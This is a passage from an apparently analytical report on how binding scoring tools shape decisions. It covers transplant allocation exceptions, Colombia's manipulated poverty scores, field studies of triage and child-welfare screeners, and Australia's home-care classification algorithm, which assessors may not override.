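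Regional review boards decide on these requests, but the patient gets the higher status as soon as the hospital submits the form, whereas a client in Washington's home-care system has to wait for the committee to agree. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,508 patients with exception requests, more than a third of all adults who joined the list between October 2018 and May 2025. The boards approved 96.9 per cent of the requests. A request typically took three days to reach the board, and 26 per cent of the patients had received a transplant before it arrived.

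Of these patients, 174 received a heart based on a request that the board later refused. Ahn and colleagues had full records for 163 of the hearts and calculated that hospitals could have offered them to 11,374 other candidates first, though each heart could have gone to only one person. Of the candidates passed over, 1.4 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks, and 34 per cent received another heart.

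A high approval rate could mean that the boards are lax or that hospitals mostly ask for good reasons. Coemans and colleagues tested this by comparing the rates at which patients died or became too ill for a transplant. The table shows these rates as multiples of the status 6 rate.

| Status | Patients who met the standard criteria | Patients with an exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
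| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

In the two highest statuses, patients with exceptions were at somewhat lower risk than those who met the criteria, which is one of Ahn and colleagues' complaints about the system. But a status 2 patient with an exception was still at far higher risk than a typical status 3 patient, so moving everyone with an exception down a level would have been a worse mistake. In statuses 3 and 4, patients with exceptions were at higher risk than the others. Coemans and colleagues conclude that exceptions put patients in roughly the right status, and that OPTN should reduce the need for them by using better objective data.

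This comparison was possible only because the registry marks exceptions, but it does not record whether a doctor chose a pump partly to give the patient higher priority.

### The liver score and its exceptions

Liver allocation depends much less on the choice of treatment than heart allocation does. MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) is a formula that uses blood tests to estimate how likely a person is to die soon without a transplant. A doctor can't raise the score by choosing a device, but she can report false data. In a German scandal that became public in 2012, doctors at several transplant centres had reported dialysis that their patients never received, which raises a MELD score. This was fraud, which differs from the use of discretion because it makes the record false. When a doctor gives a heart patient a balloon pump, the record is accurate even if her motives were mixed.

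MELD does not capture all of a patient's suffering or risk. *Evaluation and management of primary sclerosing cholangitis patients awaiting liver transplantation* gives the examples of severe itching and repeated bile-duct infections. Liver cancer can also kill a patient whose liver still works well enough to give a low score. Review bodies therefore award "exception points" that move such patients up the list. Practice varies even within one country. In a recent survey, four of five Canadian provinces gave points for repeated bile-duct infections, but only Ontario had specific criteria for itching.

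If many patients receive exception points, everyone else needs a higher score to reach the front of the queue, which for a patient without an exception means becoming sicker. *Fair is fair*, a 2017 article, reports that points for liver cancer were followed by a steady rise in median scores across American regions, and that the cancer patients who received them did better than other patients. It also cites a study of almost 79,000 patients from 2005 to 2012. In that study, the regions with the least severe shortage of livers had the largest share of patients with exception points, so the points were evidently not just a response to severe shortages.

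A rule change at a transplant programme in Atlantic Canada offers a rough test of whether exceptions for some patients displace others. Until 2020 the programme gave liver-cancer patients a fixed 22 points when they joined the list. *Median Meld at Transplant Minus 3 Reduces the Mortality* reports that fewer patients without liver cancer died waiting after the programme set the award at three points below the median score at transplant. The comparison covers one programme before and after the change, so something else may have contributed.

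In May 2019 OPTN moved American liver exceptions to a single National Liver Review Board, which decides before a patient gets any points and publishes detailed guidance. Ahn and colleagues report that decisions became faster and approval rates fell significantly, with no effect on deaths on the waiting list. The regional boards had therefore probably granted some exceptions that patients did not need. The result also weakens the usual argument that exceptions should take effect at once because patients would die during the review.

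A national board began reviewing exception requests for children awaiting heart transplants in June 2021, according to *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board*. Hospitals have since differed less in how often their patients get exceptions to the top status. But a national board can't make up for criteria that suit one disease better than another. After a rule change in 2016, top-status exceptions rose 13-fold for children with dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease that stretches the heart, but only two- to three-fold for children with two other heart-muscle diseases. *Cardiomyopathy as indication for pediatric heart transplantation* links this to higher death rates in the other two groups, for whom mechanical pumps also work less well.

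### Colombia's poverty score

In social programmes, the inputs are mostly answers to questions. In the 1990s Colombia's government set up a "Census of the Poor", known as SISBEN, to decide who should receive subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. Interviewers asked families about their housing, utilities, schooling, income and household members. A government computer program turned the answers into a score from 0, for the poorest, to 100. To qualify for most programmes, urban families needed a score of 47 or less. Municipal officials ran the interviews and processed the answers, but they were not supposed to depart from the score.

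*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed records of about 18 million people in urban areas. Some time after July 1997, the government showed local officials how the formula worked. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew over time. There had been no consistent gap before.

Camacho and Conover then recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. The results matched the recorded scores in most cases, so someone must usually have changed the answers or entered false ones, rather than typing over the final score. The manipulation was cruder in four municipalities, which recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced.

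They also looked for families with almost identical answers in the same municipality and month, and flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with half of the people in a nationally representative survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them scored 31, and their records had the same supervisor and the same person entering the data.

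Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations. They found no jump at 47 in independent household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, where a recession would also have lowered scores. Officials had not shifted their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods, as they might have if they had got better at finding poor families. The jump was larger in municipalities with closer elections for mayor. It also appeared smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations, which might have made cheating riskier. Camacho and Conover's published version, from 2011, describes the jump as corrupt behaviour.

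The study is therefore strong evidence that people will change inputs once they know the formula and stand to gain, but much weaker evidence about professional judgement. Some interviewers may have adjusted an answer because they thought a family deserved insurance, but nobody could have made that judgement about 45,000 people in a day.

### Interpreting a cluster at the cut-off

Economists call such a cluster "bunching". To detect it, a researcher counts the people at each score and uses the counts further from the cut-off to estimate how many to expect near it. In a care tool where the higher level starts at 50, she might expect 100 people at 49 and 96 at 50. If she finds 60 and 136 in the files, there are 40 fewer people than expected at 49 and 40 more at 50. She can reasonably guess that about 40 per cent of those who would have scored 49 got an extra point.

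Bunching is harder to interpret on short forms. A care form with a dozen items may produce some totals more often than others even when everyone is honest, because certain problems tend to occur together. Researchers can check for this by comparing the scores with those from before the agency introduced the cut-off, or from a region with a different one. Bunching tests can also miss blatant fraud. The 45,000 people with a score of 31 were too far below the cut-off of 47 to add to the jump there.

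Even a clear cluster has several possible explanations, and other records can help to separate them.

| Why people cluster just over the line | What else a researcher should find |
|---|---|
| Assessors adjusted answers to reach the higher level | The extra points are mostly on items that depend on impressions, and a second assessor who doesn't know the cut-off scores the same people lower |
| Assessors corrected mistakes | The second assessor agrees with the corrected answers |
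| People's needs increased | Scores rise across the whole range, and hospital records or independent surveys show a similar change |
| Assessors learned to ask better questions | Scores change as staff gain experience, including for people far from any cut-off |

If the agency moves the cut-off from 50 to 55 and the cluster moves to the new cut-off within a few months, neither a change in need nor better interviewing plausibly explains the shift.

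Honest corrections can still bias the results. Suppose applicants need a score of 50 to qualify for a higher level. Of 200 applicants, 100 should score 49 and 100 should score 50, but assessors give ten in each group the other score. The files then show 100 people at each score. If assessors recheck only the people at 49, they correctly move ten of them up to 50, leaving 90 people at 49 and 110 at 50. Ten of those 110 keep the higher level by mistake because nobody rechecked their scores. An agency that wants accurate scores should therefore recheck cases on both sides of the threshold.

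Comparing assessors can also suggest whether some of them adjust answers. If an agency assigns applicants by rota, each assessor should see a similar mix of people. Suppose one assessor places 20 per cent of her applicants at the higher level and a colleague places 35 per cent. If the colleague's scores are higher throughout the range, she is probably more lenient or more thorough. If she only has more scores just above the cut-off, she may be adjusting answers to reach it. Researchers would have to ask her why.

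### Rescue, displacement and damaged data

Input adjustment can help people whom a rule misjudges. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* studied patients with restrictive, hypertrophic or congenital heart disease, who generally benefit little from the treatments the new rules depend on. Most were in status 4 when they joined the list but in status 2 at transplant. They seem to have reached status 2 through balloon pumps rather than the exceptions meant for their diseases. Transplant rates rose significantly for the restrictive and congenital groups, and short-term results were no worse.

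Their doctors may have protected them from a rule that did not fit their cases. But if the pump did little for their hearts, some had an invasive procedure mainly to meet a criterion. Changing the treatment can therefore harm the patient directly, unlike changing an answer on a form.

Donor hearts are scarce, so an earlier transplant for one patient means a longer wait for another, whose doctor may stick to drug treatment or whose hospital may seldom request exceptions. Ahn and colleagues found that the share of patients with exception requests ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across hospitals, with a median of 26 per cent. Very small programmes could explain the extremes, but a patient's priority still depends partly on where they are treated.

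Patients with a durable left ventricular assist device, a heart pump implanted for long-term use, lost priority on the heart transplant waiting list in 2018. *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* counted only 80 of them among the 3,214 adults on the list on 1 June 2025. Ahn, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *Potential Impact of the OPTN Status Escalation Policy*, report that OPTN has approved a policy to raise stable patients to status 3 after six years on the device and to status 2 after eight.

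The 2018 rules may still have done more good than harm. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compared high-urgency patients before and after the change, excluding those on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. Deaths on the waiting list fell from 19 to 7 per cent, and the wait fell from 71 to 19 days. But the new high-urgency group covers different statuses from the old one. If doctors moved healthier patients into it, the death rate would fall even if the rules saved no lives.

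The same effect can mislead the people who maintain a rule. Suppose 100 patients have pumps and 10 would die waiting. Because pumps now bring priority, doctors insert them in another 200 patients, of whom only 4 would die waiting. The death rate among pump patients falls from 10 per cent to less than 5 per cent (14 in 300). A committee might conclude that pump patients don't need such high priority and move them all down, including the original 100, whose risk hasn't changed.

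OPTN's committee considered moving the balloon pump to status 3 but decided that this could disadvantage patients for whom the pump was the best treatment. It chose instead to require evidence that inotropes had failed. Ahn and colleagues favour a newer risk score, based mainly on five blood measurements, that gives no points for a balloon pump. With such a score, a doctor would have less reason to choose a treatment to raise a patient's priority.

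Changed answers also spoil a common way of testing whether a benefit works. Researchers would normally compare Colombian families scoring just below 47, who qualified for insurance, with those just above, who should have been otherwise similar. Once officials moved some families below the cut-off, the two groups were no longer alike, and Camacho and Conover warn against the comparison. A care agency that compared falls and hospital admissions on either side of its cut-off would have the same problem if its assessors had changed answers.

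Changed answers can also distort the formula. If enough assessors overstate the memory problems of people who wander at night, an analyst may conclude that memory problems predict accidents better than they do and give them more weight. Someone who wanders but has a good memory would then be less likely to get the help they need.

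## Observation and interviews: how assessors work with tools they cannot change

A case file can show that a score changed but seldom why, so researchers have also observed and interviewed assessors at work. Most of this research comes from five kinds of workplace. Few of the tools were strictly binding. Staff could usually override the result, but they had to write a justification, find a senior colleague or risk a poor audit. The studies therefore provide more evidence about tools that are difficult or risky to override than about tools that staff are forbidden to override.

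In English children's services, software controlled the procedure more than the result. Researchers who observed the work for two years explained in Community Care, a trade magazine, that the government first set tight timescales and a standard record for initial assessments. It then introduced the Integrated Children's System, which manages social workers' decisions and actions according to national standards. The researchers' papers include *Performing 'initial assessment'* (Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues, 2010) and *Children's services in the iron cage of performance management* (Wastell, White and colleagues, 2010). The papers share several authors, so they count here as one setting.

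Gillingham and Humphreys (2010) studied child protection staff in Queensland, Australia, who used four "Structured Decision Making" tools when they took in and investigated cases. A research centre in Wisconsin developed the tools.

The largest body of observation concerns telephone triage, in which a call handler decides how urgently a caller needs care and from whom. For *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* (2013), Pope, Halford and colleagues spent 491 hours at three English services between 2008 and 2010 and interviewed 64 people. The services were a 999 ambulance line, a new single number for urgent care and an out-of-hours family doctor service. All three used NHS Pathways, the software that now supports the national 111 line. Call handlers, who need no clinical training, work through its questions until it gives a "disposition", such as an ambulance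 or a visit to a pharmacy. They may rephrase questions and probe for detail. Pope and colleagues also saw them override dispositions and leave the program early.

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) is based on about 37.5 hours researchers spent with nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. Staff had by then used the county's risk score for about five years.

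The fifth group of studies covers homelessness services in the United States and Canada. Many use the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that scores how vulnerable a homeless person is and helps to decide who gets scarce housing first. USC's *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023) says it was until recently the most widely used tool of its kind, and more than one in four of about 400 local planning bodies in the United States reported using it. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports that its creators have since withdrawn their support for it. Moon and colleagues studied Toronto, which has its own assessment tool. They interviewed 31 staff and watched 21 at work for about 60 hours.

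### Deciding first and filling in the form afterwards

Gillingham (2014) examined one of the four tools, the Family Risk Evaluation Tool, and found that practitioners in Queensland regarded it as "just another form to fill in". It did not help them decide, so it was no use for directing services to the children who most needed them. Such a form might as well be filled in after the decision, but anyone who later reads the file could mistake its risk level for the reason behind that decision.

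Something similar happened in homelessness services. Moon and colleagues cite interviews by Karusala and colleagues, who found that clients' data did not necessarily determine which service they were matched with. Caseworkers formed their own view of how vulnerable a client was and then turned it into data.

Two of the five settings show this pattern. At the out-of-hours doctor service, call handlers sometimes skipped the software altogether for dying patients. A manager told Pope and colleagues there was no point putting such patients through questions that a doctor would only ask again.

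There is evidence of the opposite in Allegheny, where screeners run the score before they make a recommendation and some staff have changed their decisions to match it. But screeners often had an opinion before they saw the score. Kawakami and colleagues heard that they used to read a family's history and bet on what the score would be. Forming an opinion first can be useful, since a screener who expects a 6 and sees a 19 has a reason to look again. It becomes a problem when staff fill in the form to match their opinion, because they then can't use the result to catch their own mistakes.

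### Answering to reach a result

The clearest example of staff trying to change a score also comes from Karusala and colleagues' interviews. When a client's risk score didn't fit a worker's impression, the worker sometimes reassessed the client to justify matching them with a particular service. *Fitting Stories* describes a related practice among outreach workers, who presented homeless clients in ways that would qualify them for housing. The workers negotiated these stories with both the clients and the officials who controlled access.

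A higher score on a second assessment may also be more accurate. Moon and colleagues explain that homeless people often mistrust staff who ask long and intrusive questions, and may refuse to share information. Suppose a woman scores 6 at her first interview because she says nothing about her stays in hospital. A month later she knows her caseworker better, mentions the hospital stays and scores 9. Even if the caseworker asked for the second interview to raise the score, the 9 is still the better measure.

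Clients can adjust their answers too. The CEPAT Work Group's *Minnesota Coordinated Entry Assessment Tool Survey* (2019) summarises a statewide survey that officials ran after concerns about the VI-SPDAT. In comments published by Minnesota Housing, one respondent recalled seeing a man who had already been assessed tell two others how to score higher. The same respondent thought some people try to appear more stable than they are, which would lower their scores.

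Allegheny's screeners have few answers to adjust, but one told Kawakami and colleagues about not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" if this would raise the score unfairly. The aim here was a lower score, to protect a family from investigation. The tool's designers had told staff little about how it worked, to discourage them from manipulating it, but staff experimented anyway. Some calculated a score without a particular relative, then added the relative and compared the results. Kawakami and colleagues describe this as a way of learning how the tool behaved, but a screener could use the same method to find the version she preferred. She couldn't change much, though, without making the saved records less accurate.

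Staff in two settings shaped their answers with the score in mind, though the evidence from Allegheny is slight. At the out-of-hours doctor service, call handlers had less need to do this because they could leave the program before it reached a disposition.

Binding scores seem to be only part of the reason that records are not neutral. Toronto's intake process records people's needs and directs them to support without a predictive risk score, but Moon and colleagues found that staff still used rules of thumb when collecting data, partly to help clients get services they badly needed. Removing a binding score would therefore not guarantee neutral records.

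### Complying without belief

Several screeners and supervisors in Allegheny felt pressure not to disagree with the score too often. They had attended or heard about monthly meetings where the county's analysts discussed how often staff overrode the default to investigate. Nobody knew whether there was an acceptable rate, but some thought they had exceeded it in certain months.

As a result, some staff sometimes agreed with the score against their own judgement. One worker, who had helped a screener with a case in which the allegation was minor but the score was high, explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Staff who overrode the score also had to write an explanation. The designers had intended this to make them reflect, but staff found it tedious, and Kawakami and colleagues think they may sometimes have agreed partly to avoid the extra work.

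By contrast, Allegheny County DHS's own *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024) states that screeners "always maintain the discretion" to treat the score as one part of a wider judgement. Both accounts can be true, since staff may formally have this discretion but feel that using it is risky. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnography of a Wisconsin agency, also describes staff using algorithmic decisions under legislative and organisational pressure.

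Agreeing with the score also caused problems. Supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that investigators complained about being sent to families who did not seem to need a visit. The investigators could not see the score, which made the decisions to send them hard to explain.

In England, deadlines and audits produced another kind of formal compliance. Broadhurst and colleagues describe shortcuts that social workers seemed to need because the timescales were fixed. Wastell and colleagues found clear signs that social workers' discretion had been reduced. In their paper's subtitle, they warn of "Švejkism", named after the soldier in Jaroslav Hašek's novel who undermines his superiors while appearing to obey them.

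Queensland, with its unused risk form, is the third setting with this kind of compliance. But staff can also comply because they believe in a tool. Pope and colleagues found that 999 call handlers had to use the software but mostly trusted it. One called it "a very safe system to use, used correctly". They also shared its purpose, because they resented sending ambulances to drunk callers and people with minor ailments.

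### Passing the case to someone with more power

The telephone services gave staff an official way to pass on a difficult case. Developers had tried and failed to make the software handle complex calls, so managers at the 999 line added clinical supervisors, usually nurses or paramedics, whom call handlers could consult. The urgent-care line adopted the same role.

Pope and colleagues describe one call to the urgent-care number in which the software selected an ambulance within 19 minutes. The patient refused it. The call handler rang the clinical supervisor, left the program early and booked the patient an appointment at a primary care centre for that evening.

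The national 111 line divides the work similarly. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* explains that call handlers can seek help when a case is complex or needs a clinical opinion. A clinician may then speak to the patient, immediately or in a later call, and can combine the software's guidance with clinical knowledge. Clinicians can also take over a call, according to *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*. The person who revises the result therefore often hears from the patient directly, unlike the committee in Washington State that decides on extra home-care hours.

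Allegheny's screeners always need a supervisor's decision, and they pass on what callers have told them as well as the score. In Minnesota, the survey respondent who had seen the coaching wrote that some clients have a provider who can dispute a low score, and worried about clients who don't have one. This is the unequal access that theory predicts when staff cannot correct a result themselves, but one person's comment doesn't show how often disputes succeed.

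Three of the five settings have some form of escalation, but staff did not always use it. A 999 call handler sent an ambulance on her own initiative to an anxious elderly woman, although the software had not indicated one. The woman had difficulty hearing and speaking, and had already talked to two services. Referring her to a third would have meant more questions and perhaps more distress. The handler called her decision "naughty", but added that she had not overridden the software recently. Like the staff in Allegheny, she seems to have thought she could override it only occasionally, whatever the merits of the case.

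The out-of-hours service had no clinical supervisors. When the software looked likely to recommend a pharmacy visit within three days, some call handlers exited it early and gave the caller a doctor's appointment. They had always seen their job as getting people to a doctor. In effect, they escalated the case by using some of the doctors' time that the software was meant to save.

### Facts without a field

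Allegheny's software has categories for allegations, such as neglect or a caregiver's drug use, but no way to record much of what a caller says. In one case, staff were worried about a relative who was visiting a child. The tool had no record of the visits and gave a low score, but staff sent an investigator anyway. In another, the score seemed high because it included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode it.

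Screeners also recognised what they called "retaliation reports", in which parents in a custody dispute repeatedly report each other. Each report can raise the score, even if the child is in no danger. A screener who has spoken to the family may know this, but she has nowhere to enter it. Kawakami and colleagues think that such knowledge helps explain why Allegheny's staff caught many of the wrong scores in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study.

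These facts still informed the decision, because people made it. But the county lost some information that could have improved the tool. Staff were also meant to report wrong scores in the text box where they justified overrides, but they rarely got a useful reply. Some replies simply explained why the score was right, and some staff stopped commenting. The theoretical argument that fixed forms waste what assessors know is therefore only partly right about Allegheny. Staff still used what they knew in decisions about individual families, but the designers often did not hear of it.

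The VI-SPDAT can also miss facts that its questions cover, because it depends on clients' own accounts. Moon and colleagues cite Slota and colleagues' objection that very vulnerable people cannot always speak up for themselves. Someone too confused to describe his illness could get a lower score than someone who clearly describes a milder one.

In two settings, therefore, the score misses important facts. Toronto is the best counterexample because staff there keep updating a client's record as he tells them more, so they can later add what he left out on the first night.

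### Telling the client that the system decided

Evidence is thinnest on how staff explain a result they disagree with. An assessor might say "the computer won't let me" to avoid blame, but with a binding tool this can also be true. Hearing this may even help applicants, who then know that they have to challenge the rule because arguing with the assessor won't change the result.

None of the five settings provides a clear example of staff using the software as an excuse. In Allegheny, supervisors couldn't cite the score to investigators who had no access to it, and some staff wanted the tool to give reasons they could pass on. Homelessness staff in Los Angeles have had to decide for themselves whether to tell clients their scores.

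The telephone services offer some evidence of the opposite. Callers often rejected the software's disposition, and call handlers then negotiated with them. An out-of-hours call handler described letting the program run to "pharmacy within three days" and callers then insisting on seeing somebody. Staff who can change the result have less reason to blame the software, and they have to defend their choice.

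### Distress and resignation

Resignation is clearest in Allegheny. Staff there told Kawakami and colleagues that they now disagreed with the score less often and had fewer critical discussions about it with coworkers. They had got used to the tool and given up hope that their comments would improve it.

Most staff knew very little about how the score worked, and one compared using it to "religious faith". A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 when nothing in the case appeared to have changed. Staff had also worked out some rules for themselves, not always correctly. They believed that reports with more people got higher scores. Additional parents and alleged perpetrators did raise the score, but additional children lowered it.

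In Los Angeles, homelessness staff have described the VI-SPDAT interview as traumatic for themselves as well as for their clients. The questions and the shortage of housing, rather than the binding score, may explain some of this. HUD's *Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System*, on homelessness services in King County, Washington, also reports that people, especially those from marginalised groups, found the system disempowering.

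The telephone services again differed from the two settings where signs of distress or resignation appeared. Some 999 call handlers had feared the software would reduce their skills, but Pope and colleagues concluded that they learnt new ones, including how to handle long and difficult conversations. Working with clinical questions gave them more status, and the freedom to use some of their own knowledge may have made the job more satisfying and kept more of them in it. An agency that removed this freedom might also lose some of the goodwill the software depended on.

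### Staff who welcomed the constraint

Some staff felt protected by a standard procedure. A senior manager at the out-of-hours service valued the software because medical royal colleges had agreed to it, which made the service feel more secure if a patient sued. Call handlers had more mixed feelings. One pointed out that people with 60 hours' training and no medical background were now doing work that the service would have had to pay a nurse twice as much to do.

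Staff at the new urgent-care number found the rules easier to accept. They had no earlier routine to give up, and Pope and colleagues report that passing an audit made them feel good at their job. Unlike 999 staff, they also had no targets for how often to reach particular dispositions. Being checked may therefore be less of a problem than being checked against a quota, which Allegheny's staff also suspected.

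Others valued consistency. In *What benefits do homeless systems get from by-name data*, 35 administrators from 28 American communities said that shared data on individual homeless people made their services fairer and more efficient. Moon and colleagues likewise found that Toronto's standard processes helped front-line staff cope with uncertainty. But the administrators were judging the whole system, and did not have to tell individual people that they would not get a room.

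Front-line staff can welcome data and still want to make the decisions themselves. *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (2025) describes fieldwork at a large Canadian shelter from 2022 to 2024, where researchers and staff designed a program for exploring the shelter's records. Staff were still reluctant to hand over decisions about vulnerable people to data systems. Some of Allegheny's staff took a similar view. They focused on whether a child was safe now and thought a forecast for the next two years could usefully add to their judgement, but they were unsure how to combine the two.

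### How often, and with what harm

Interviews can show that a pattern exists, but not how common it is. Several of Allegheny's 13 interviewees said they sometimes go along with a score against their judgement, which could mean once a year or once a day. The county's records can't show which, because they cover how often staff overrode the flag but not how often staff accepted it while disagreeing with it.

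Observation can miss behaviour that is fairly rare. Kawakami and colleagues saw screeners make seven recommendations with the tool and supervisors make 14 decisions. If staff went against their own judgement in one case out of 20, the chance of seeing no example in 21 cases would be 0.95²¹, or about 34 per cent. Staff may also behave differently when a researcher is sitting next to them, particularly if they already think someone is counting their overrides.

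Finding out whether anyone was harmed is even harder. A supervisor who investigates a family only because of the score may cause a needless visit or discover a danger she had missed. Researchers can't tell which from her account, because she believed from the start that the score was wrong.

The English researchers made some of the strongest claims about harm. *When policy o'erleaps itself* (2010) describes unsafe practices resulting from the Integrated Children's System, and *The Chiasmus of Design* presents evidence that policies meant to make children safer had the opposite effect. Broadhurst and colleagues say only that this may have happened. They looked for "latent conditions" for error, meaning weaknesses in a system that make mistakes more likely. Observers can see a social worker rush an assessment to meet a deadline, but to learn whether rushing led to injuries, they would need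 to follow many children, including some assessed without the deadline.

Hospital records can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* cites a study by Lewis and colleagues in which 11 per cent of patients advised by telephone triage to look after themselves went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Of those who went, 88 per cent had urgent needs and 37 per cent, or about four in every 100 people advised to look after themselves, were later admitted to hospital. Some had probably become more ill since the call. Lewis and colleagues also found that fewer than 70 per cent of patients sent an ambulance or told to go to an emergency department attended one, which they saw as a sign of excessive caution.

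These figures measure the whole service, so they can't show whether call handlers who left the program early did better or worse than the software would have. To find out, researchers would have to link each override and early exit to what later happened to the patient, and compare those outcomes with outcomes from similar calls in which staff accepted the disposition.

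## Australia's home-care classification: a tool assessors may not override

Most staff in these workplaces could change a result if they justified it. Australian assessors lost that power over home-care funding on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect and the government launched Support at Home. This national programme pays for services such as cleaning, meals and gardening so that older people can stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews each applicant and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a national digital form. Software then works out whether the applicant qualifies for continuing support and, if so, at which of eight funding levels, and the assessor must recommend that level even if they think it is wrong.

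The tool affects many people. *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, published by Head Topics, reports that more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages on 30 June 2026 and over 106,000 more were waiting for their approved level of help. The tool is also unusually well documented, because the health department has released internal emails, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (the federal watchdog on government administration) has investigated, and a Senate committee has questioned officials.

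### From the answers to a funding level

The IAT contains 11 validated instruments, standard tests or questionnaires that researchers have checked for accuracy. Assessors use the ones that suit the applicant. For example, the de Morton Mobility Index measures how well someone moves, and the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment tests memory and thinking in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people.

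Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the classification algorithm. It starts with what the person can and can't do, then accounts for how much of the needed help they already get. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make the person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help. The result is a Support at Home level, a place in a separate programme for people who need less help, or a finding that the person qualifies for neither.

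In an invented example, two women need help to shower. One has a son who helps her every morning and the other has nobody, so the layer for existing help separates them. If the second woman also has an illness that makes every task harder, the compounding factors might separate her from an equally frail neighbour who also has no help.

Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets the criteria for each level. But in October 2025 an official told colleagues by email that the Rules spell out only the layers for ability and existing help. The Rules omit the regression equations on which the compounding factors depend. These equations are weighted sums, with weights that statisticians estimate from past cases. The official added that the department had taken the same approach with the nursing-home funding algorithm.

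An Australian applicant could not calculate her own score from the Rules alone, although the department relied on the Rules to bind her assessor. An applicant in Washington State can calculate hers from the published regulations. The equations blur the department's distinction between a rules-based algorithm and AI, because the simplest kinds of machine learning also fit a formula to past data.

A separate algorithm puts each Support at Home applicant in a priority category, which affects how long they wait. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a family's complaint to the Ombudsman about a mother with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. A single complaint can't show how often this happens, but it does show that the priority category can cause problems even when the funding level is right, since someone whose disease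 progresses quickly may need a higher level by the time the money arrives.

Neither algorithm uses what the assessor writes in free text. If a daughter explains that her father is getting worse by the week and no item captures this, the assessor can write it down, but the note will not change his level or his wait. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the independent senator David Pocock asked officials what the point of assessors was if they couldn't override the algorithm and it didn't use their qualitative input. The inquiry heard that the assessors were there to run the tool.

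Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* objects that the errors of the 11 instruments compound when the tool combines them. If each instrument were right for 95 per cent of people and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57 per cent (0.95¹¹). That figure overstates the problem, because few applicants need all 11 instruments, a small error often leaves the level unchanged, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The article's stronger argument is that no studies have tested how well the combined assessment predicts the services people use or what happens to them. The tool is mechanical in Grove and Meehl's terms, but without that evidence the department can't claim the accuracy they found in formulas tested against outcomes.

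### How assessors lost the override

The department began a three-month trial of the IAT in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then hired Taylor Fry, an actuarial consultancy, to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on. The consultants mainly considered a system that would run alongside existing funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly setting anyone's funding. They thought it prudent to run any such system this way for a time before full use.

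Taylor Fry did not review the modelling, and its report excluded the question of whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The consultants said an important consideration in their review was that the department could keep a person in charge of the final funding decision. They understood that the department would test the model thoroughly before using it, and that the results would help determine how much responsibility that person kept.

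The trial produced little data on some of the assessment tools. Assessors used two incontinence scales and a depression scale with fewer than 3 per cent of people each, or at most about 660, probably because few people qualified for them. They also seldom used the cognitive tests, including the Kimberley assessment, in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important.

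The shortage of Kimberley assessments is awkward for the department because officials later prepared an answer saying that assessors could not override the algorithm for First Nations people but should consider using culturally appropriate instruments. The shortage doesn't prove that the algorithm treats these applicants unfairly, but it is a good reason to check their results separately.

According to The Medical Republic, the decision to remove the override dates from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, delivered in May 2024. Open Forum says the removal went against expert advice. Yet in mid-October 2025, about two weeks before the launch, officials were still drafting notes to explain the override and discussing example scenarios.

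The department issued the new assessment manual on 31 October, the day before the launch. Assessors could now override the tool only to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as restorative care, end-of-life care and transition care. They could no longer use an override to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

The announcement called this a clarification, but one of the department's prepared questions began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement" and asked how anyone could know that the algorithm would give the correct outcome. The suggested answer was that the algorithm was built on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors would use their judgement when completing the form, and that the department would monitor and update the algorithm. Taylor Fry had reviewed the data from those assessments, which came from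 the trial, but had not considered whether the tool could replace a human decision-maker.

The override function stayed in the software, but assessors had to give a reason to use it, so the screen presented a soft stop even though the rule was binding. The department's papers say it planned to monitor use of the function from 1 November and to raise any use outside the guidance with assessment organisations as part of contract management. At first the department would be "supportive and educational". These organisations have a lot at stake. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* puts the value of their five-year contracts at A$1.5 billion.

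Allegheny's screeners worried about overriding too often even though the county allowed it, so Australian assessors, who may not override, have even more reason to avoid the override button. The department's count of overrides can identify staff who break the rule, but it is a poor way to learn where the tool goes wrong, because it leaves out any assessor who accepts a level 3 that she believes should be a level 5.

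### What the delegate decides

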